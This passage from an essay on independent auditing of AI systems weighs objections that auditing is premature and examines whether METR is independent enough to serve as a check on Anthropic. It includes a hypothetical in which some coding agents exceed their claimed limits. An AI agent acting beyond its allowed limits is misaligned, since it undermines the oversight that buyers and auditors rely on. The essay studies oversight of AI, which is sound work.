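Auditors who insisted on all of this might sign almost nothing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, makes a version of this objection about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore considers talk of auditing premature, and argues that outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the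 systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

The objection is strong for claims such as "catastrophic risk is very low", where nobody can say how many runs would settle them. It is much weaker for the coding agent. Four of the seven requirements in the evidence table only narrow the claim, and the developer in the example still got a useful opinion after failing to prove its original claim. An auditor who can't give any assurance can still report the tests and their results without drawing a conclusion. Accountants call this an agreed-upon procedures engagement, and it doesn't count as assurance under ISAE 3000.

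Signing too easily also does harm. Suppose 20 of 100 agents exceed their claimed limits. A strict auditor approves 64 of the 80 good agents and 1 of the 20 bad ones, so about 1.5 percent of the approved agents are bad. A lenient auditor approves all 80 good agents and 10 bad ones, so about 11 percent are bad. The strict auditor has unfairly held back 16 good agents. The lenient auditor's signature is still informative, because it lowers the chance that an agent is bad from 20 percent to 11. But buyers who stop making backups because an agent is "audited" may end up worse off than if nobody had signed.

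Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks embedded evaluators already create this danger. He argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and that METR isn't independent in the sense accountants use. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but the equity rule doesn't cover friendships or the company's power to end the arrangement.

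These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something, but weaker reasons to dismiss METR's findings. METR publicly rejected Anthropic's survey evidence while Anthropic held a veto over the review. Readers can check METR's published criticisms against the survey's wording, regardless of its staff's friendships, but they can't check the conclusions it drew from redacted evidence. Independence matters most for those conclusions, and readers should give them less weight until a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer, has seen the same material.
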